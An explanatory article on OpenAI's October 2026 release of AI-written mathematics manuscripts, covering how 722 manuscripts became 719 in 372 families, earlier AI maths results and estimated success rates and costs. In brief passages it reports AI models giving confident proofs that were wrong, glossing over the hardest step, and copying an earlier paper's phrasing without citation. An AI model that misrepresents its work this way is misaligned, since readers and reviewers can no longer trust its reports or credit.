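# OpenAI's October 2026 release of 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts

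## What did OpenAI release, and where does the number 719 come from?

On 6 October 2026 the American AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing files, mostly computer code. OpenAI produced them with an AI model that it had not released to the public. They address research questions in number theory, geometry, algebra, computer science and mathematical physics, some of which specialists had worked on for many years. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of an error, which left 719. OpenAI sorts these 719 documents into 372 groups, and the number of problems that the model solved is much closer to 372 than to 719.

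### Some terms

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. One from geometry asks for the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have known for decades that seven colours are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are too few, so the answer had to be five, six or seven. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers part of the release, includes a result titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". On its own, such a result is progress but not a full solution, because the answer could still be six or seven.

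A proof is a chain of reasoning that establishes a statement in every case it covers. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, starts with any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore not on the list, so no finite list of primes is complete.

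A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think is probably true but have not proved. A single counterexample disproves it. For example, the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Counterexamples in research are much harder to find. A conjecture that goes back to Karol Borsuk in 1933 is that one can cut any bounded shape in n-dimensional space into n + 1 pieces, each smaller across than the whole. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed in 1993 that this fails in some very high dimensions. OpenAI's release has an entry on dimension nine, where a counterexample is a shape that cannot be cut into ten such pieces. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples in the release out of 372 results, about a fifth.

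A manuscript, or preprint, is a research paper that no journal has published yet. One of OpenAI's manuscripts is 199 pages long and concerns the Riemann zeta function, which number theorists use to study the spacing of the primes. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a formalization is a theorem and its proof written in Lean. For the zeta function result, Leech and colleagues report that the theorem's statement takes only nine lines of Lean and uses the standard definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Since a complete Lean proof exists, we can say that the model proved this theorem. Many other manuscripts have no complete Lean proof, so we can only report who has checked their arguments so far, and how.

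### The announcement and the repository

OpenAI announced the release in a short post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It attributed the results to the same internal model that had produced its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The post doesn't give the number of manuscripts or problems. Those numbers come from the repository, the public collection of files on GitHub.

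Besides the manuscripts, the repository has a catalogue that numbers the results and sorts them by field, a log of corrections, and the Lean files. OpenAI described the Lean files as formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more as it obtained them. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI warned in its introduction to the repository, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

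OpenAI also estimated the computing time behind the results and disclosed how many problems it had given the model. For only ten of the results, it published the prompts people typed in and a summary of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". The objection is fair, since a trace would be the full record of what the model wrote while it worked, including the dead ends, and a summary leaves most of that out. For the other results, a mathematician who wants to know how the model arrived at an idea has only the finished manuscript.

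OpenAI released the manuscripts with protocols for revising and citing them. A journal article stays fixed after publication, but OpenAI can replace a file on GitHub at any time, so a mathematician who builds on a manuscript needs to be able to say which version they used. OpenAI had consulted an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish, and wrote that it was still considering hosting the papers on sites run by the mathematical community.

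OpenAI also promised better citations and clearer exposition in later releases. It said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major results from AI, and that it was working towards releasing the model. It gave no dates or funding amounts for any of this.

### From 722 manuscripts to 719, and to 372 families

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October. It withdrew three of them on 7 October because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That left 719. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, but these stayed in the collection, so the total did not change.

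OpenAI groups the 719 manuscripts into result families, so the manuscripts can outnumber the problems they address. According to Adrien (2026), in *Une IA produit 719 démonstrations mathématiques inédites*, an article on the French site Techno-Science, a family can include several proofs of one proposed discovery, alternative methods, or consequences of it. Family 102, for instance, is titled "The Unique Games Conjecture and optimal approximation thresholds". The conjecture is about how hard it is to solve certain puzzles even approximately. Computer scientists already knew that, if true, it determines how close any fast algorithm can come to the best answer for a range of other problems. One paper on the conjecture and another on those limits would count as two manuscripts but one discovery.

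Families contain about 1.9 manuscripts on average, but their sizes vary widely. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 73 papers in 40 families in theoretical computer science, and 50 papers in 37 families in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, so at least 24 of the combinatorics families consist of a single paper. Other families are far larger. DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, traced 16,576 references in the manuscripts to 9,399 human authors, and recorded how many manuscripts and how many families cite each of the most-cited authors. The mathematician Ben Morris is cited in 14 manuscripts from only two families, so one of those families must contain at least seven manuscripts. The manuscript total therefore includes some discoveries once and others seven times or more.

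Even 372 is only an approximate number of problems. Some families cover more than one problem, such as family 119, which deals with two named conjectures. In others, the model improved on known results without answering the underlying question. Family 107, for example, is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Its title gives an exponent of "at most 9/4", where the exponent measures how quickly the work grows as the tables get larger. This is an upper limit, and the open question is how low the exponent can go. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, or roughly 235.

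The three withdrawals did not change the number of families. Others had reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and Adrien reports 719 in 372. Either every family that lost a manuscript still had at least one left, or OpenAI kept an empty family in its list.

### How the numbers spread

Journalists took different figures from the same repository. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put 722 papers in the headline, as did TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). TechSpot also mentioned the 372 groups and the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had the model attempt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) probably has the most careful short description, 372 results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on open problems". Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just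 posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, kept to "hundreds" in the headline. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, wrote of "722 research papers with AI-created solutions", which readers could easily take to mean 722 solutions.

| Figure | What it counts | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts on 6 October, before the withdrawals | Retraction Watch, Constantin, TechSpot, Palazzolo, DePue, Leech and colleagues |
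| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October | Adrien |
| 372 | Result families | Slashdot, TechSpot, DePue, Adrien; as "problems", Retraction Watch and Leech and colleagues |
| "more than 350" | Probably the 372 families, rounded down | Origin unclear |

None of these headlines contains the phrase "719 solved problems". The closest is Adrien's, which translates as "An AI produces 719 new mathematical proofs". In the article, however, he writes of manuscripts and families, and warns that a manuscript is not a confirmed discovery because it may contain a hidden error, rely on too strong an assumption or repeat a known result. The Spanish edition's web address contains "719 demostraciones" ("719 proofs").

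Counting the manuscripts as 719 solved problems is a mistake that rests on two assumptions. The first is that every argument in the collection is correct, including those that neither a computer nor a specialist has checked. The second is that each manuscript fully solves a separate problem, and this inflates the count more. Even if every remaining manuscript were free of errors, there would still be only 372 families, and by OpenAI's own classification more than a third of them stop short of a full solution.

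Leech and colleagues use loose wording too, as the headlines do. In the same summary where they report the 63%, they write that the model solved, or claimed to solve, 372 of the 4,000 problems it received. By the stricter standard, the figure should be about 235 rather than 372.

The latest dated count of OpenAI's repository, Adrien's from 11 October 2026, is 719 manuscripts in 372 families. In *oai-math-revised*, a guest post published on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog on 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they found hard to follow in places and short of citations. The rewritten papers are kept in a separate repository and don't count towards the 719.

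## What had AI done in research mathematics before this release?

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems, but people had already solved them. By September 2026, an OpenAI model had settled one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In the months between, people repeatedly argued about whether AI results were new and who deserved credit for them.

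### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash for solutions to some of them. They were scattered over more than 1,000 papers until 2023, when the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. The site had nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, and AI companies later began using it as an informal test for their models.

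In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) quotes Bloom's reply, which called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found other people's papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted his post.

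Searching the literature this well is useful, but finding an old proof doesn't show that a model can produce a new one, and the two are easy to confuse. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first solved entirely by an AI. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price next used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve number 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. They had a solution by 4 January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

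Google DeepMind worked through 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. In January it reported solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May a second DeepMind team reported solving nine out of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

### The first First Proof test

To test whether a model can produce a new proof, you need questions whose answers aren't in any paper or on any website. Eleven mathematicians published ten such questions on 5 February 2026 as *First Proof*. Each question had come up in the research of one of the eleven, who had found a proof of about five pages or less and not published it (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later.

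Most of the questions are lemmas, smaller statements that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. Question 6, for example, is whether every network contains a fairly large set of points whose links to each other account for only a small part of how well connected the whole network is, under a precise definition.

The organisers tried publicly available models themselves. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that the models produced a confident proof for every question, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, and a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed.

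OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at first thought that six had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI had lowered that number to at least five (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and accepted that its answer to question 2 was wrong (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

Five out of ten is OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts. The organisers didn't grade anyone's answers in this round. OpenAI's staff suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. It's hard to say how many questions the model would have solved without this help. Mathematicians' reactions varied. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were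 "in shock", while Barreto was somewhat disappointed.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the second round of tests themselves and had 30 experts referee the answers. At least one of the four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten new problems. The referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest one. Several solutions to one problem copied phrasing from an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, without citing it.

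### The unit-distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since nearly every point has one neighbour to its right and one above.

Erdős got more pairs at distance 1 from a grid by choosing a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. In a large grid of n points with whole-number coordinates, a point in the middle has 12 others at distance exactly 5: four along the axes, and eight that are three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives close to 6n pairs. Other distances work even better, and the best choices give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in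 the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was much higher, about n^(4/3).

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ is enough, however small, because Erdős's extra term eventually falls below it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes an explicit version with a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

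The construction starts from the same grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, with many more elements of length exactly one, and turned each system into a set of points on the plane. Number theorists already had the tools to show that suitable systems exist, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

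In the same set of remarks, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he had first misheard the result as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a program might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. After seeing the argument, he guessed that a fairly short list of hints, starting with the suggestion to look for a counterexample, would have been enough to lead an expert to it. He said he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, but if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

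Bloom thinks people had missed the construction because finding it took someone who would spend serious time trying to disprove a statement that Erdős himself believed and who also knew the right parts of number theory, an unlikely combination. He was a little less impressed once he learnt that the result was a counterexample, which he thought taught people something about geometry, but less than a proof would have. Still, he and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

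### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. They include work on how tightly balls can be packed in high-dimensional spaces, how hard it is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point (a question related to cryptography), and how fast the chance of winning falls when two players who share quantum particles play many copies of a game at once.

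One of the ten settles a question Erdős asked about colouring the lines between points. If every two points in a set are joined by a line, and each line has one of two colours, six points are enough to guarantee a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. With three colours, it takes 17 points. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases.

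Astra also wrote a Lean proof for each of the ten, while people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

OpenAI's original announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gives roughly $2,000 as the price of "the total number of tokens" needed to solve "these problems" (tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies charge for). OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More math breakthroughs from GPT models* (2026), wrote that this figure was for all ten results combined, which makes the average about $200 each. Willison (2026), however, understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result. The $2,000 covers finding the ten solutions but not training the model. Brown also said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, and gave no cost for those.

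The main complaint was about credit. OpenAI had written that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. He said OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper, which he called research misconduct.

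Another result shows that some groups, algebraic objects that describe symmetry, can't be approximated by finite ones in a particular way. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas, and blamed the company's publicity instead. OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress, said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper. The Lean files couldn't have prevented any of this, since Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas come from.

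Other companies' models could do some of the same work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to the company's model Claude Fable and had solutions to half of them within a day, without internet access. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this is easier once you know which problems an AI can solve. But Alpöge had already used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem about polynomials. In early September 2026, Axios reported in *AI is changing math* that an unreleased Claude model had greatly improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis.

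### The Navier–Stokes result and the dispute over it

The open question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million.

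OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, concludes that a blowup can happen. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The official problem allows such a force in a proof of blowup, so the result settles the problem as posed. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

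OpenAI started work on 1 September, running many copies of a new internal model as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. About 100 agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

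About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released a blowup result for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had worked on it as a private collaboration, using models from several companies, including OpenAI, and had a Lean proof by 22 August. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then used the same method on the full problem. He had asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on drafts the pair had put into its coding tool, Codex, and said he got no answer. He didn't claim to know that it had. He also objected to how OpenAI dealt with them before the announcement. By his account, one of its proposals was that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and he refused.

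OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its work. It says it heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority, that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it, and that it accessed no specific user data. It recognises that the pair were first with the Euler result that includes an outside force, which OpenAI's own result does not. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, although OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method.

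OpenAI and the pair both drew on earlier published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so their similar methods don't show that OpenAI copied the pair. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built blowups by adding up an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the outside force they needed wasn't smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story.

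OpenAI wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. For other mathematicians, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the issue is whether they can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

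## How did the model produce the results, and at what success rate and cost?

OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 families of results. OpenAI says an average result took one prompt, one agent, and about as much computing as a ChatGPT subscriber might use in an afternoon. It has published much less about the failed attempts.

### From prompt to manuscript

An agent is a copy of a model that works through many steps without a person directing each one. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, reported OpenAI's statement that a single agent with a single prompt had generated almost all of the results. Dent says "most", which could leave more than a hundred exceptions out of 372, while "almost all" allows perhaps a few dozen.

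One exception is the theorem establishing a strip where the Riemann zeta function is never zero. Leech and colleagues report OpenAI as saying that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more computing than the others. That is reasonable, but a different procedure could also mean several agents, several rounds of prompts or mathematicians suggesting an approach. The complete Lean proof doesn't show which of these it was.

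Other results may not fit the "one prompt, one agent" description either. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release. Four other manuscripts cite the zeta function theorem. An agent that starts from one prompt can't use another agent's unpublished theorem unless someone gives it access. Perhaps OpenAI put earlier results into later prompts, let agents search them, or had one agent produce all the parts of the Hilbert proof. In the first two cases the description would still be accurate, but the agent would have had a good deal of help from earlier runs.

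After the model produced its attempts, OpenAI had to find the good ones. Public models in the First Proof test gave confident proofs even for questions they got wrong. If the internal model does the same, OpenAI had thousands of plausible documents to sort through. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, which establishes that they are correct. For the rest, OpenAI must have used some other test, such as asking experts or having models grade the arguments, but its announcement doesn't describe one.

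OpenAI also doesn't explain in the announcement how the proofs became manuscripts. For the ten results in August, people prepared the papers with GPT-6 Astra. Formalization seems to have been a separate step that often came later, since OpenAI was still promising to add Lean files "as we obtain them".

### The success rate

Of the 4,000 problems, 372 (9.3%) led to a published family of results. Stricter definitions of success give lower rates.

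| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| A published result family | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's classification | about 235 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row will grow as OpenAI adds Lean files. It also includes some proved results that settle only part of their problem.

All three rates assume that each family corresponds to one problem. Some families address two named conjectures, which would raise the true rate. Two families might also have come from one prompt, if the agent found something unexpected, which would lower it. Neither is likely to change the 9.3% figure much. Whether OpenAI published every correct result is a bigger uncertainty. If it left out some that it considered too minor, the model's real success rate was higher than the published one.

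The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues report that the release has apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model succeeded on only about 8% of the other 3,500. That would be odd, because people have usually worked longer on the more important problems. OpenAI may have spent more computing on them, or the model may have had more literature to draw on. OpenAI may also never have posed many of the 500, in which case the success rate on those it did pose was above 18%.

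### Where does the 45% come from?

Leech and colleagues call 372 out of 4,000 "insanely impressive", but note that it is below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, for which they link to an X post by Elliot Glazer. The 45% may come from a chart that OpenAI showed with its Navier–Stokes result in September. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the chart covered a selected set of open problems and that the internal model's highest pass rate was nearly 48%, about three times the best rate for GPT-6 Astra. That would put Astra at around 16%. The connection between the 45% and this chart is only a guess, because the figures differ.

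If the chart is the source, the October rate could be much lower for several reasons, even if the model was no worse. The chart's problems were a selection, while OpenAI probably had to include many less suitable problems to reach 4,000 in October. The answers to the chart's problems also had to be gradable, which favours problems whose solutions are easy to recognise. Yicai gives the nearly 48% as the model's highest rate, which suggests that OpenAI tested it under several settings, probably with different amounts of computing. At 48%, the 4,000 problems would have produced about 1,900 results.

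The only evidence of the August release's success rate is a rumour. On Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated word from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of about 2%. If the rumour is right, the rate rose more than fourfold in two months, although a change in the list of problems could explain some of the rise.

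### Three hours of ChatGPT Pro

OpenAI says that the average result used "the equivalent compute of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". Pro is a ChatGPT setting for hard questions, in which the model works on its answer for much longer than usual. The three hours are a measure of computing, not of how long an agent ran. If the internal model uses more computing per minute than the model behind Pro, for example, an agent could do that much computing in less than three hours.

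For 372 results, this comes to about 1,116 Pro hours, or 46 and a half days of one subscriber's ChatGPT thinking around the clock.

The three hours probably don't include failed attempts, though OpenAI doesn't say so in the announcement. If the 1,116 hours covered all 4,000 problems, each attempt would have averaged only 17 minutes, which seems short for research problems. The $2,000 figure for the August results also left out failures, and OpenAI calculated it using its Sol model's prices, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

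If each failed attempt instead used as much computing as a successful one, the total would be 12,000 Pro hours, or about 32 for each published result. The real total could be higher, because an agent can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit. It could be lower if agents gave up early on hopeless problems.

From the three hours, Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, though they stress that both ranges are very rough. Willison gives the price of GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 20 million tokens would cost $1,000, which matches their upper limit, and 1 million would cost $50, which is half their lower limit. OpenAI hasn't published a price for the internal model, and the price it charges customers for a model differs from what it pays to run it.

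| | Successful attempts only | All 4,000 attempts, if failures used as much |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro hours | 1,116 | 12,000 |
| Total cost | $37,000 to $372,000 | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Cost per published result | $100 to $1,000 | $1,100 to $11,000 |

The right-hand column is more relevant to someone considering this for their own list of problems, since they would also pay for the failures. Neither column includes the cost of training the model or the time people spent choosing problems and sorting through the answers. It's unclear whether the three hours include writing the manuscripts and the Lean files.

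Even so, the computing was modest compared with September's. At 20 million tokens each, all 4,000 attempts would have used 80 billion tokens, less than the roughly 130 billion that OpenAI gave for the Navier–Stokes proof alone. Either the zeta function theorem also took far less computing than Navier–Stokes, or OpenAI left it out of the average. If OpenAI included it, the theorem can't have used more than the 1,116 hours that all the results used together, which is at most about 7 billion tokens on the same estimate.

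### How much did the model do by itself?

Only ten results, less than 3% of the 372 families, have a published prompt and reasoning summary, so outsiders have little evidence of how autonomously the model worked.

A prompt can state only the problem, or it can include hints like those Gowers listed for the unit-distance conjecture. Someone who asks the model to disprove a conjecture, or tells it which theory to use, has already done some of the mathematics. Readers can check the ten published prompts for such hints, but OpenAI chose which ten to publish, so they may not be typical of the rest.

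There is some evidence that a model can manage without hints. eWeek reports that Alpöge used only a generic prompt when he had Claude Fable redo the August problems, and that the model worked with full autonomy. But he knew that an AI could solve those problems. OpenAI can't have known that about most of its 4,000 problems, and the low success rate fits with this. The low rate also makes it less likely that mathematicians wrote careful hints for each problem, which would have been an enormous amount of work for 4,000 prompts. They could have written hints for a few dozen problems that they cared about most.

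We also can't tell from the phrase "a single prompt" how many times OpenAI used each prompt. It could have sent the same prompt to 20 separate agents and kept the best answer, much as it did for some First Proof questions, and each result would still have come from one agent and one prompt. Someone who tries a prompt only once may therefore not get the same result.

The ten summaries are more useful for tracing where an idea came from than for measuring how autonomously the model worked. In August, OpenAI published model-written reconstructions of how the ideas developed. Both kinds of text can make a search look more direct than it was, and they might omit human intervention.

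According to OpenAI, the model produced almost all of the results without human guidance after the first prompt and without a large team of other agents. But people built the list of problems, and OpenAI decided which answers to publish. For most of the results, it is unknown how much mathematics the prompts contained.

### Which model was it, and can people use it?

OpenAI didn't name the model. In its September post on Navier–Stokes, it described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", as Axios reported. OpenAI said that month that it was still training the model, so a later, stronger version may have produced the October results.

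It is unclear whether OpenAI has since released the model under a public name. A newer OpenAI model with strong results in mathematics could be the same model, a smaller one trained with its help, or a separate project.

Once people have access to the model, they can run the ten published prompts and count how often it succeeds. They would need a version that finished training before 6 October and has no internet access, because otherwise it could get the proofs from OpenAI's manuscripts. A fairer test would be to give the model new problems, using only their statements as prompts, and to publish every failure along with the successes.

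## Which fields do the results cover, and how many solve their problem in full?

OpenAI sorted the 372 result families into 17 fields. The largest field, theoretical computer science, has about a ninth of the families. OpenAI classifies 63% of the families as solving their problem in full, 27% as solving special cases, and the remaining 10% or so as making some other kind of progress.

### The 17 fields

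| Field | Result families | Share of 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 10.8% |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 9.9% |
| Algebraic and complex geometry | 36 | 9.7% |
| Number theory | 31 | 8.3% |
| The other 13 fields together | 228 | 61.3% |

These counts come from *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), an overview of the repository by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The other 13 fields average 17 or 18 families each, and none has more than the 36 in algebraic and complex geometry, the third-largest field. Their subjects include group theory, topology, logic and mathematical physics.

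A French news article, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), takes the even spread as a sign that the model is a generalist. The model can work in many areas, but whether it is equally good in all of them depends on how many of the 4,000 problems came from each field. If OpenAI posed 800 problems in theoretical computer science and 200 in number theory, for example, the model did about three times as well in number theory, even though it had fewer results there.

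### Where did the problems come from?

The Proofs and Prompts blog post *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to the release. In one, Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI hasn't shared how it selected the problems. We can still learn something from the results about where the problems came from.

Some problems come from famous lists. David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900, and the release includes a version of the tenth for fractions. Other families deal with parts of two Millennium Prize Problems: the Hodge conjecture and a conjecture about elliptic curves. Many more are conjectures named after the person who proposed them, such as Koebe's (1908), Mahler's (1939) and Hadwiger's (1943).

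Other problems started as questions in research papers. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights one that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, the quantum version of bits, and most operations on a large number of qubits would take it an impractically long time. Aaronson and Kuperberg asked whether every operation has a lookup table of ordinary yes-or-no answers that would let a quantum computer carry it out quickly. The answer in OpenAI's manuscript is yes, the opposite of what most specialists expected. Using such a table in practice would still require an efficient way to fill it in.

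One family concerns a game in which two players take turns marking squares on an unlimited grid. The first player, Maker, tries to complete a given shape, and the other tries to prevent this. Snaky, a bent line of six squares, was the only shape for which nobody knew who wins. The family's title in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, "Snaky in 21 Maker moves", suggests that Maker can always complete the shape within 21 moves.

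All these problems have precise statements that someone could paste into a prompt. In a lot of mathematical research, people first have to work out what the right question is. The release provides little evidence of how well the model would do that.

### Full solutions, special cases and partial progress

The percentages Leech and colleagues report correspond to roughly 235 full solutions, 100 special cases and 37 families with other progress. These labels describe how much of its problem a manuscript would settle if its argument is correct, whether or not anyone has checked it.

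One full solution is family 159, which concerns a conjecture of Erdős about evenly spaced numbers. Erdős conjectured that a set of positive whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length if the sum of its reciprocals eventually passes any limit. The primes are such a set, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grows past any limit, although very slowly. They include 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29, a run of five with a gap of six. The conjecture doesn't apply to the square numbers, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 2.

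Ben Green and Terence Tao showed in 2004 that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length, but the conjecture covers other sets too. Erdős had offered $5,000 for the general statement. 机器之心 lists the family as having a Lean formalization, so the model has proved the conjecture for all of these sets.

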